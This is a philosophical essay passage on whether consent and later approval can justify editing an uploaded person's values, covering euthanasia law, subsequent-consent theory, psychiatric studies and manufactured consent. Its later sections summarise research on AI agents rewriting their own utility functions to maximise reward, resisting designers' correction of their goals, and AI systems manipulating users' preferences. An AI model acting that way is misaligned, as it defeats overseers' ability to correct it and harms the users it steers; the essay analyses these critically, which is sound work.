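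On Jaworska's view too, the loyal Ana's present values decide the matter. Dresser's view leads to the same conclusion if Ana can no longer care about independence. But an engineer could restore almost any capacity in an uploaded person, so it is hard to say what such a person can't care about.

The result of Franklin-Hall's test depends on how the engineers build edit C. He describes a contented husband and father, Don, who once meant to stay a bachelor and now finds that wish alien. Don can still see what appealed to him about it, so he is answerable for the change. If the engineers strengthen Ana's devotion to the firm but leave her able to appreciate independence, she is like Don, and her current values have authority. If they also block that appreciation, she has not revised her love of independence, and it remains one of her interests. A crude edit that blocks the appreciation would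 therefore leave Monday's Ana with more valid claims than a careful edit that preserves it.

Ana's consent on Monday doesn't change this result. Franklin-Hall observes that someone may be responsible for an accident that changed his values without being answerable for abandoning his old ones. Ana chose the edit, but if she can no longer appreciate what she gave up, her choice doesn't make the loss a considered change of mind. Franklin-Hall leaves aside whether values must also be free from manipulation to represent a person. That omission is serious for edit C, because an engineer could preserve Ana's understanding and still determine the conclusion she reaches with it.

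Where old and new values conflict, he suggests imagining the unimpaired person observing her later life, sympathizing with it, and deciding what she would want if she were about to take the later person's place. This gives the earlier perspective some priority, which he justifies because only the unimpaired person can consider both perspectives. That reason no longer applies after a careful version of edit C, because both Anas can consider both perspectives. Someone could in principle start a saved copy of Monday's Ana and ask her, but the loyal Ana would be just as qualified to answer.

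Even if a person's interest in independence survives, it wouldn't permit the engineer to act on it by force, because a competent woman may refuse something that would be good for her. Franklin-Hall explains what is good for a person and sets aside her right to control her own life.

### A written request and a patient who resisted

In 2016 a Dutch doctor euthanized a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, acting on her written request. She had asked for euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, but had also written that it should happen when she thought the time was right. In the home she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was not yet time. The doctor judged she could no longer decide, put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and began the fatal injection. The woman moved to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

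A district court cleared the doctor in 2019, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld that result in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may follow an earlier written request when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to form or express a will. The other legal conditions must still be met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. If the request is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using what else is known about the patient's intentions. But the doctor must also watch for behaviour or remarks that suggest the patient's situation is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

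I find the document's wording the most troubling part, because a request to die when "I" think the time is right leaves the decision to the later self. The court allowed the doctor to depart from that wording once the later self could no longer decide, and it did not need to hold that she had become another person. Its reasoning doesn't help an engineer facing the loyal Ana, who can decide what she wants and is saying so.

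The Dutch committees that review euthanasia revised their code in November 2020 to follow the ruling. Doctors don't have to agree the time and method with a patient who can't understand the conversation, and they may sedate her first if they have reason to expect agitation. Canada set a stricter rule on resistance in March 2021. Its criminal law now allows some people who are near death and have arranged an assisted death to waive the final confirmation in case they lose capacity. Words, sounds or gestures of refusal cancel the waiver, but involuntary reactions to touch don't count as refusal. Quebec began accepting advance requests from people with illnesses such as dementia in October 2024.

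The Canadian rule would suit edits better. A doctor who mistakes a gesture for a refusal may prolong suffering that the patient had asked to avoid, whereas an engineer who makes the same mistake with Ana can usually ask her again. Sedating or pausing her first would remove the resistance without showing whether she meant it.

### What follows for the three edits

After edit A, there is little reason to doubt that Ana is still the woman who signed. She has lost one desire, which she had already disowned, and she can remember and explain what it was like to have it. If she later says that she misses it, she is responsible for that opinion, and the engineer should listen.

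Edit B leaves Ana's values mostly in place. She still loves the person who died and doesn't know about the death. Franklin-Hall denies that people must remember having held a value to be answerable for giving it up. Even someone who has lost all memory of her past can reconsider her old reasons, particularly if others tell her what used to matter. Ana can do this only if somebody tells her. Suppose she had promised to look after the dead man's sister. While nobody mentions the death, she neglects a promise she would still want to keep, and her neglect can't count as a decision to drop it. Her consent on Monday might cover the missing memory, but others would have to keep the promise for her or tell her why it matters.

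With edit C, the question of whether the loyal Ana is still the person who agreed gives the engineer no good reason to enforce the anniversary clause over her protest. Her refusal carries more weight if she is the same person, and he lacks her consent if she is someone else. Monday's Ana could avoid the confrontation by choosing the loyalty that fades by itself, because the edit she authorized would then include the end of the loyalty. If the loyal Ana asked to stay loyal, she would be asking for a further edit, which the engineer could decline.

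### Consent for a copy

Ana might instead agree to an edit that she doesn't expect to undergo. Suppose the firm offers to duplicate her on Friday, leave one Ana as she is, and apply edit C to the duplicate before it first runs. In return, the unedited Ana gets extra running time.

Parfit describes a traveller who is scanned and stays on Earth while his replica wakes on Mars. They can talk on a screen, but if one pinches himself the other feels nothing, and it seems clear they are two people. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives a similar case where a man called Dave is uploaded and his brain is left intact. It is natural to say that the biological Dave keeps Dave's friends and possessions, while the digital Dave has some rights but no claim to those. Both Anas are software, so neither can point to a surviving brain to show that she is the original.

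Chalmers also mentions theories on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. Before the edit, the two Anas might be equally close to the earlier Ana. Afterwards the unedited one would be closer, so the edit would make the duplicate a different person, and Ana would have consented on that person's behalf.

Parfit's view gives her signature more force. He thinks a person's relation to a replica contains what matters in ordinary survival, even if the replica is not that person. If Ana signs before the duplication, the duplicate inherits her memory of signing and her reasons for it, so the signature has about as strong a connection to the duplicate as to the Ana who stays unedited. If she signs after the two have begun separate lives, the signature has no such connection to the duplicate, who has to decide for herself whether to consent.

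But Ana may sign early only because she expects somebody else to be the one edited. Suppose, as before, that she values being edited at −10 and the extra running time at +6. If she counts only the unedited Ana, the offer is worth +6 and she accepts. If she gives equal weight to waking up as the edited or the unedited Ana, it is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−10) = −2 and she declines. If she signs because of the first calculation, her signature is poor evidence of what she would accept for herself.

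A better check is to run the duplicate unedited for an hour and ask whether she still agrees to the edit. She may have signed willingly on Monday but feel differently now that she knows she is the duplicate. Her refusal should count as much as Ana's would, since she is the one the engineer is about to edit. But a refusal would leave the firm with two people to run and no loyal employee, so it has a motive to make the edit before she wakes.

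## What approval after the edit is worth

The firm may want to edit the duplicate before she wakes because it expects her to be pleased afterwards. Suppose it removes her craving without asking, and a week later she thanks the engineer. Her thanks might show that the firm was permitted to edit her, that nobody should blame the firm, or that the edit was good for her. These are separate claims, and her thanks can support the third even if the firm had no right to edit her.

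### Glad, but still wronged

*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) discusses a traveller who misses his plane because a gang knocks him unconscious. The plane explodes and kills everyone on board. The traveller is very glad he missed it, and his gladness is excellent evidence that missing it was good for him, since he knows what happened and wants to live as much as he did before. But he can still say the gang had no right to hit him, and he can demand compensation.

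Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, makes the same point about a marriage. A man's wife leaves him and breaks his heart. Later he marries someone he loves more, and he comes to think his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she could not use his present happiness to show that he had. Husak thinks people often see an event more favourably years later, but that this does not amount to consenting to it.

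Permission has to come before the act. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) borrows an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, in which an owner comes to approve of a theft, but the approval doesn't turn the theft into a loan. A right to refuse protects its holder by letting her decide before anyone acts, and Gunderson argues that it would protect her very little if everyone had to wait and see whether she approved later. Ana would have even less protection, because the firm could act first and then influence what she approves of.

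Whether to blame the editor depends mostly on what he knew at the time. Suppose the engineer confuses two files and removes Ana's craving when he meant to edit someone else. She is delighted, but he was still careless. If she had been in danger and he had strong evidence that she wanted the edit, he might have an excuse even if she later resented it. Ana can also forgive him, giving up a complaint she was entitled to make.

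Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, describes a real case in which these judgements differ. A woman named Jessica stood on a cliff edge, attached to a rope swing, and repeatedly told her boyfriend not to push her. He pushed her anyway and laughed. Viewers of a video of it called him a monster, until Jessica explained that she had told him earlier to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun thinks this makes him seem much less of a jerk, but still concludes that he wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent by the time he pushed.

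### Carter's subsequent consent

Some philosophers have tried to show that later approval can count as permission. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) develops this suggestion into a theory that also covers adults. Carter calls an act paternalistic if it coercively interferes with another person mainly for that person's own good.

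Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out Carter's conditions. The person may consent explicitly before or after the interference. It is also enough if she is disposed to consent afterwards, if asked or on learning a relevant fact, even if nobody ever asks her.

Carter saw that an interferer could cheat by causing the consent. Carter's 1974 thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, excludes consent gained by "warping" a person's preferences, as well as consent based on missing information or a logical error. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Carter's later article requires that the interference itself not cause the consent. The interferer may not brainwash the person, distort her desires or beliefs, or withhold relevant facts.

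The rule works well for a man whom a stranger drags off an unsafe bridge. Being dragged doesn't change what he values, so his later opinion of it is his own. The rule is much harder to apply to an edit. Ana approves of edit A because she is relieved, and the edit caused her relief, so a strict ban on approval caused by the interference would exclude even the best case. If the ban covers only warped preferences, someone has to say which changes count as warping, because edit A changes her desires too.

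One sensible test of whether Ana's later approval counts is whether she wanted the change beforehand. Under this test, the approval has no independent authority, because her earlier attitudes decide whether it counts. If the firm may remove the craving, it is because of what Ana wanted before the edit, and it would be much safer to ask her then.

Edit B fails Carter's requirement about information, because Ana no longer knows about the death when she says she is content. Edit C may not fall under the theory, because the firm makes it for its own benefit. For the theory to apply, the firm would have to show that it installed the loyalty mainly for Ana's welfare.

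### Not minding

Critics objected that nobody can consent to something that has already happened. Chwang replies that they have confused consent with gratitude. A man can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while preferring his own, so he can consent to something he doesn't want. Consent requires not minding, which Chwang explains as giving up any claim to compensation. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's article and asked permission afterwards. Chwang didn't want the citation but didn't mind it, and told the student so.

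Chwang makes a good case that people can adopt this attitude as easily after the event as before. But the student who cited the draft needed Chwang's answer because Chwang could still have objected. The answer settled the matter between them, which is close to forgiveness, and Chwang is willing to call it forgiveness. It is less clear that the student had permission to cite the draft all along.

Another objection is that later consent depends on luck. If lightning killed the person before she could give it, the same interference would be wrong only because she died too soon. Husak raises a similar problem about a father who makes his four-year-old eat vegetables before ice cream. If a bus kills the boy before he is old enough to appreciate this, the father was no less justified. Husak concludes that the father was justified because the restriction was mild, was likely to work and protected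 the health of a child too young to decide well, and not because of the boy's later opinion.

Chwang answers that prior consent depends on luck in the same way. A trickster might convince a surgeon that a patient has agreed when she has refused. If the surgeon's reasonable belief clears him, then a reasonable expectation of later consent should clear other people too, whether or not lightning strikes. But this reply is awkward for edits, because whoever had the most control over Ana's answer would have the most reason to expect a yes. An engineer who removes cravings might be 80% sure that his customers will approve, while the firm could be 99% sure that Ana will approve after edit C, because it designs her loyalty.

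Chwang avoids this result by denying that consent counts when mind control produces it. If someone had an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion outweighs the one she has afterwards. If she had none, as with a child in a cult, whether her consent counts depends on whether it was produced in a way that bypassed her rational faculties. Chwang doesn't say exactly which ways of producing consent are acceptable.

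For edit C, Ana's earlier opinion settles the question. If she refused on Monday, her refusal outweighs Saturday's approval. If she agreed on Monday, the firm can appeal to that agreement and doesn't need the approval. The question about routes is harder, since every edit bypasses persuasion. Nobody reasoned with the man on the bridge before dragging him back either, but he later assessed the rescue with the same beliefs and values as before. Unlike edits B and C, edit A leaves Ana nearly everything she would use to assess it, if it goes as planned.

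Chwang also accepts that in matters as intimate as sex, a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later. Someone who agrees to sell his Beatles albums and then changes his mind deserves less protection. Changing a person's values is surely closer to the intimate case. So even on Chwang's theory, the firm could not edit Ana while she objected and then rely on her thanks.

### Thanks from a reasonable person

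In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank you" theory of civil commitment. His test is whether a reasonable person, given an illness as serious as the patient's, would give up some freedom in this particular hospital for treatment that has produced a known range of results in similar patients. The patient must also have a serious illness that doctors can diagnose reliably, and her refusal must be incompetent. Although the theory's name suggests that her later thanks would justify holding her, they are not part of the test.

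This excludes approval that the treatment produces, because no drug given to the patient can change what a reasonable person would accept. It also requires the hospital to show, before it detains anyone, that it can offer a treatment that works. The drawback is that the patient's own thanks no longer count toward the justification, since the theory only predicts them.

Stone's test is most convincing where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, as with relief from terrifying delusions. Reasonable people disagree about how much independence to give up for a contented working life, so they could not settle whether Ana should have edit C. And if the firm measured results in similar cases by asking its other loyal employees whether they were satisfied, it would be counting the very approval that Stone's test excludes. Ana would also be lucid when she refused, so the theory would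 not allow anyone to overrule her.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan defended compulsory treatment for addiction in *Denying autonomy in order to create it* (2008). He argued that addiction already coerces the person, so requiring treatment for a time, for example with naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, could restore their ability to choose. Caplan compared this with rehabilitation after a severe injury, where staff often continue for a while even when a despairing patient tells them to stop.

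On this argument, later approval would be worth something because the person giving it can choose freely again. Naltrexone blocks a drug's effects but doesn't give the patient an opinion about compulsory treatment, so it is unlikely to produce her approval directly. A court or clinic could also look for signs of recovery other than approval, such as whether she keeps to plans in other parts of her life.

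Edit A resembles this treatment if Ana's craving overpowers her. But many people with addictions respond to prices and rewards, and some stop without treatment, so a diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to refuse. Caplan's argument doesn't help the firm justify edit C, because Ana can already choose, and making her so loyal that she never considers leaving would not make her freer.

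### What patients say afterwards

For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), William Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 psychiatric patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission. Not all of them were there under legal compulsion. The researchers interviewed 267 of the patients again four to eight weeks after discharge. Among those who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% now said they had needed it.

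This is a large change of mind, but the patients had not become grateful. They felt as coerced at the second interview as at the first, and their attitude to the hospital had not improved. Someone can think both "I needed treatment" and "they should not have treated me like that". In Chwang's terms, the study doesn't show whether these patients minded.

Stefan Priebe and colleagues studied compulsory patients in England for *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009). They collected records on 1,570 people, interviewed half of them in the first week, and reached 51% of those interviewed a year later. Of the patients they reached, 40% considered the original admission justified. Patients who had been more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to think so.

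Only about a quarter of the 1,570 patients gave an opinion after a year, and those who approved made up about 10% of the whole group. The true approval rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all the missing patients disapproved, to about 85%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are angry with a hospital may well refuse an interview about it, and people who are very ill or have moved away are hard to find.

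A larger study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), lost fewer people. Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 compulsory patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission, 1,809 of them again after one month and 1,613 after three. Depending on the country, between 39% and 71% thought after one month that the admission had been right, and between 46% and 86% thought so after three.

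Approval therefore varied with the country and with the date of the interview. Husak asks which later moment should count if a person resents an interference, then welcomes it, then resents it again. This is a serious problem if later approval counts as permission, because the same detention cannot be wrong in the first month and permissible in the third. It is less serious if approval is only evidence, because a researcher can use the answers from both months and consider that the patient may be better informed by the third.

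None of these studies can show how much of the change was better judgement. Patients may have recovered and seen their earlier state more clearly, adopted their doctors' account of it, or simply forgotten how bad the ward was. One respondent to the survey by Gergel and colleagues agreed, looking back, that illness had removed the capacity to decide, but remembered seeing things very differently while detained. That change is reassuring in a patient who also sleeps, works and reasons better than before. Ana would have no comparable recovery after edit C, since she was well when the firm edited her.

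### When the device alters the judge

Deep brain stimulation comes closer to an edit. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and doctors can then adjust the current from outside. Changing the settings can change a patient's mood within minutes, and the new mood can change the patient's opinion of the settings.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Medication did not control the mania. He would have to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on, or in a nursing home with it off, when he was mentally well but severely disabled. His doctors switched the device off, judged him competent in that state, and asked him to choose. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric hospital.

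The doctors were right not to rely on what he said while manic, because the mania could have made him enjoy being manic. With the device off, he could remember both conditions and compare them. His immobility still influenced his answer, since someone who can hardly move has an urgent reason to want to move and may give too little thought to what he will do once he can. But immobility was part of one of his options, so it was reasonable for it to affect his choice.

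In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discuss a 33-year-old German man whose stimulator treated obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. His doctors tried several settings. He reported feeling happier as they raised the voltage, until the happiness became overwhelming. They settled on a lower setting that controlled his symptoms. He later asked them to turn it up a little because he wanted to feel happier, but they declined.

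He made his request with the current already on, so the device may have distorted his judgement, though plenty of people without electrodes would also like to be a bit happier. The doctors could have learned more by asking him at several settings. If he wanted more current only when it was already high, the current was probably causing his preference. If he wanted the same setting each time, the device was less likely to be the cause. Switching it off would not have made his judgement neutral, because his anxiety might have returned and made almost any amount of stimulation look attractive.

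Both men could compare settings because their doctors could change the settings back. If Ana's edit is permanent, the firm can only ask Ana as she is after the edit.

### How much a yes should count

Suppose an adviser thinks there is an even chance that a certain kind of edit is good for the person who has it. From past cases, she knows that people approve after 90% of good edits and 30% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 edits, 500 would be good and 450 of those people would approve. Another 500 would be bad and 150 of those people would approve. Of the 600 who approved, 450 had a good edit, so approval raises the probability from 0.5 to

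(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the edit made people approve 99% of the time whether it was good or bad, there would be 495 approvals from each group, and the probability that an approved edit was good would stay at 0.5. Approval is evidence of a good edit only to the extent that people approve more often after good edits than after bad ones, so the adviser may learn nothing from a very high approval rate.

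| Approval after good edits | Approval after bad edits | Probability of a good edit if she approves | Probability of a good edit if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.25 |

Asking more people helps only if their approval is informative. Suppose the same edit is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, with a starting probability of 0.5 that it is good, and people answer independently. If each person approves with probability 0.9 when the edit is good and 0.3 when it is bad, two approvals raise the probability that it is good to 0.9. If each person approves with probability 0.99 in both cases, a thousand approvals leave it at 0.5. The firm could then publish any number of sincere testimonials from loyal employees without giving Ana any evidence about whether to join them.

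The starting probability also matters. An adviser might think that edits made for an employer's benefit are good for only one person in five. Even when approval is informative, with a rate of 0.9 after good edits and 0.3 after bad ones, it raises the probability that such an edit was good only to about 0.43, so the edit is still more likely bad than good.

To estimate these rates, the adviser needs a way to identify bad edits without relying on approval. She might ask people beforehand what they would count as a failure, such as losing a friendship or giving up music, and later check whether it happened. If 30 out of 100 people whose edits failed by their own earlier standards still approved, that would support the figure of 0.3. But this method gives the earlier standards a lot of weight, and someone may have good reasons for giving up music. The adviser would therefore have to look at why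 people changed their minds, including how the edit itself may have produced their approval.

The rates can also differ between kinds of harm within a single edit. Ana's approval after edit A is fairly good evidence that it didn't give her headaches or a new craving, because she would notice and complain, but it is poor evidence that the edit left her ambition intact, because she might not miss her ambition if it were gone.

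The adviser can learn more from disapproval than from approval. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, people disapprove after 10% of good edits and 70% of bad ones, so disapproval lowers the probability that the edit was good from 0.5 to 0.125. The last row of the table shows an edit that nearly always produces approval, but slightly less often when it is bad. Approval then barely changes the probability, while disapproval halves it. If a loyal Ana said she wished the firm had never edited her, the adviser should take it very seriously, because she would be saying it despite her loyalty.

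She should also find out what the complaint is about. A loyal Ana might be unhappy because the edit didn't make her loyal enough. An edit that accidentally made people gloomy could make them regret everything, even a real improvement, and their disapproval would then be as uninformative as installed approval. If disapproval were equally common after good and bad edits, as in the table's middle row, it would show only that the edit hadn't had its usual effect on her opinion.

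Ana's later complaint doesn't make the edit wrong if she gave valid consent, just as her thanks don't make it right if she refused. But a complaint does affect what the engineer may do next. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes a man who condemns the people who stopped him from crossing an unsafe bridge. They were justified if they didn't know he would object, but now that they know, they may not stop him again. If Ana says on Saturday that she wishes the engineer had left her alone, he may have done nothing wrong on Friday, but he should not then edit her regret.

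## How an edit can produce its own approval

If the engineer made a small edit to remove Ana's regret, she would go from wishing he had left her alone to being glad he hadn't. Her approval would be manufactured consent, meaning approval produced by the edit or by the way someone chose it. She would be sincere, so testing her sincerity wouldn't reveal the problem.

Bostrom and Shulman think developers should design and treat digital minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. They also think we should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, partly to guard against "engineered consent to misery". The second recommendation matters because a developer can get a mind's approval by making it think well of a bad life, as well as by giving it a good one.

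### Changing what she thinks of the edit

The firm could build approval into edit C itself, so that Ana wakes up loyal and pleased to be loyal. One sign of this would be that her approval doesn't change with how she is treated. If the firm halves her free time and she is exactly as pleased as before, her free time probably had little to do with why she was pleased.

The firm could also leave her feelings alone and remove what she would need for a comparison. Suppose she has worked for two other companies, both of which treated her better. If the engineer deletes those memories, she can honestly say that no employer has ever treated her so well. Or he could leave the memories and remove her belief that free time is worth having. She would then remember the shorter hours at the other companies but see no reason to miss them. A friend could make up for the deleted memories by telling her about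 those companies, but telling her about the shorter hours would not restore the belief.

An edit can make Ana refuse to have it reversed without making her like it. Suppose the engineer adds only a dread of being edited again. Ana may be lukewarm about her new life, but she will refuse every offer to restore the old one, even a safe and free one. Her dread would be hard to recognize as part of the edit, because many people who had never been edited would also dread being edited.

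### Choosing the edit that gets a yes

The firm can also get approval by searching for an edit that produces it. Suppose each of 500 bad edits has an independent 1% chance of making Ana approve of it afterward. The chance that she would approve of none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that she would approve of at least one is about 99%. The firm can expect to find about five such edits, and it needs only 69 candidates for an even chance of finding one.

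Nobody could make 500 attempts on a biological patient, but the firm could try each candidate edit on a separate duplicate of an uploaded person and ask the duplicates what they think. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could identify a mind's psychological weaknesses and perfect attacks that would then work on all the other copies. The firm would have edited 500 people to find its product, but Ana would hear only from the one who liked the result. The engineers might not know why that edit pleases people, and this could happen without any of them intending to change anyone's opinion of it.

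The calculation assumes that Ana's responses to the candidate edits are statistically independent. If she would reject nearly all of them for the same reason, such as a love of autonomy that none of them alters, 500 attempts might be little more likely to produce a yes than one. A firm that wanted a yes would therefore vary its candidates widely, and the edits she approved would tend to be those that happened to weaken her reason for refusing.

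An operator can also manufacture consent before the edit by repeatedly restoring Ana to that morning's state and asking again in different words until she agrees. If each wording has a 5% chance of getting a yes, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one.

Discarding edits that people dislike is still sensible. Suppose engineers start with 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are good, and people approve of 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good edits and nine bad ones, so the share of good edits rises from 10% to 91%. But if the firm then picks the most profitable of those 99, it may well end up with a bad one, since an edit that makes Ana accept worse conditions saves the firm money. Ana would need to know both how many candidates the firm tried and how it chose among the ones people liked.

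### Multiplying the person who agrees

Suppose the firm offers edit C to 100 uploaded people, and 99 refuse. The firm then makes 9,900 copies of the one who accepts. Of the 10,000 people who now exist, 9,901 are in favour, so support has risen from 1% to 99% even though nobody has changed their mind.

The copies would compete for Ana's job and also distort any survey or vote on whether such edits are acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. For the survey, Ana's adviser could count all the new copies as one opinion, but that would become unfair after they had lived apart for some years, because each would have had the chance to form its own view.

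### Twenty small edits

Someone who approves one small edit after another can also end up greatly changed. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Accepting seems reasonable, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi would stop after five pills, because he is sure he would still act on his pacifism at 95% of its original strength. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he has already taken five, so he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version 5% more murderous than himself, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

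Ana could drift in the same way if each edit kept 95% of the values she had at the time, and each new Ana approved the next edit because it changed so little.

| Number of edits | Share of the original values that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 45 | 10% |

Alexander proposes a fixed limit, which he calls a Schelling fence after Thomas Schelling's idea that an arbitrary point can serve as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He needs such a commitment because, after five pills, he will want to move the fence to 90%.

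For Ana, the limit has to refer to the values she held at the start. A rule that no edit may remove more than 5% of her current values would permit all twenty edits. A rule that she must keep at least 80% of the values she held on Monday would stop her after the fourth edit, which leaves her with 81%. The figure of 80% is arbitrary, and values are no easier to count than psychological links. Losing a fifth of her values might mean new tastes in music and food, or the end of her independence. She might do better to protect her independence and let her other values change.

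People's values also change over a lifetime without anyone having wronged them. But those changes come from many sources that push in different directions, whereas the firm could choose all twenty edits to push the same way. If Ana foresees that each edit will leave her willing to accept the next, she should treat the first as a decision about the whole series and ask whether she wants to become someone with 36% of her current values left.

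### Judging by present or future values

Her answer depends on whether she judges that woman by the values she has now or by those the woman will have. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what follows from each choice for an idealized artificial agent that can rewrite its own goals. The agent's utility function gives every situation a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores it expects over time, counting later ones for less.

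One of their examples is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns points for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If each turn counts for 90% as much as the turn before, a score of 1 on every turn adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total possible. Suppose the program would earn an average of 0.6 a turn if it kept its original function, but would play carelessly after the change and earn only 0.1 a turn by that original function.

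| | Keep the original function | Install the function that always returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn judged by the function then in force | 6 | 10 |
| Each turn judged by the original function | 6 | 1 |

An agent that judges the future by its future utility function will adopt one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic. They call an agent realistic if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how the change would affect its later choices. A realistic agent will not make this change, and Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes only modifications that are harmless by its original utility function.

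They also describe an ignorant agent, which uses its present function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change how it acts. It is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may do serious damage by accident. Ana would make the same mistake if she accepted edit C on the assumption that she would still leave a bad employer.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't imply that Ana should refuse edit A, because it covers an agent that already acts as well as it can by its own standards. Ana's craving makes her act worse by hers, so her present values can give her a good reason to remove it. Edit C is different because it would make her act worse by those values.

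Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of judging by present values. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct those goals. Likewise, once the loyal Ana judges by her present values, she has as much reason to keep her loyalty as Monday's Ana had to refuse it. The rule therefore protects whichever values a person has when she starts to apply it. The proof also covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, so it offers Ana no way to stop the firm from changing her.

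### Eight standards for an editor

Whoever carries out edits also needs to know which of a person's changing values to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems that influence their users. They represent what a person wants at a given time as a reward function, which scores the system's actions and which those actions can change.

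In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. After three exposures, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system that maximizes Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even if nobody intends it to. An assistant trained to maximize a user's future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than helping her eat well.

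Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that such a system could follow:

| Standard | How it judges what the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment by the person's values at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Everything by the values held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Everything by the values held at the start | Can lock those values in |
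| Natural shifts | Each moment by the values the person would have had without the system | Allows no improvement on those values, and some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the values develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present values | Misses long-term harm and makes the system less capable |
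| Privileged reward | Everything by one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values the person could come to have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The firm defends edit C by pointing to how pleased Ana is, and so relies on the final-reward standard. Carroll and colleagues call that standard close to a "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores everything the person thought before the change.

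Serving a person's initial values isn't safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him believing in them, even if he later prefers the truth. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry and keep him at it, even after he comes to hate the life.

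The word "could" makes unambiguous desirability far too strict a standard for an uploaded person. It would rule out edit C because of Ana's objection on Monday, but it would also rule out edit A. Engineers could give her almost any values, including a devotion to her craving, and an Ana with that devotion would object to edit A. If every possible Ana has a veto, the firm may do almost nothing for the actual one. If only some of them have a veto, someone must decide which ones, and the standard was meant to avoid that question.

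Carroll and colleagues add that the same scores could also describe a welcome influence. Suppose that Bob at first hates exercise, and the system turns him into someone who loves it. Many people would be glad for him, so we can't tell education from manipulation by the scores alone.

### Whether a value's history matters

Part of the difference may lie in how the new values arose, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Harry Frankfurt holds that a person acts of her own free will if she acts on a desire and also wants that desire to move her. Cyr calls this account "structuralist" because it depends only on how her mind is organized at the time. The loyal Ana wants to serve the firm and wants that desire to move her. Frankfurt would therefore count her service as free whoever gave her the two desires, so an engineer could meet his conditions by installing both.

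Alfred Mele's best-known objection concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over her life. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until manipulators secretly give her values like Ann's. Beth is then as devoted to her work as Ann, and endorses that devotion as fully. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this part of her life and Beth is not, although the relevant difference lies entirely in their pasts. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) uses a similar Beth, who wants to study and wants to have that desire, to show why endorsement alone seems insufficient for responsibility.

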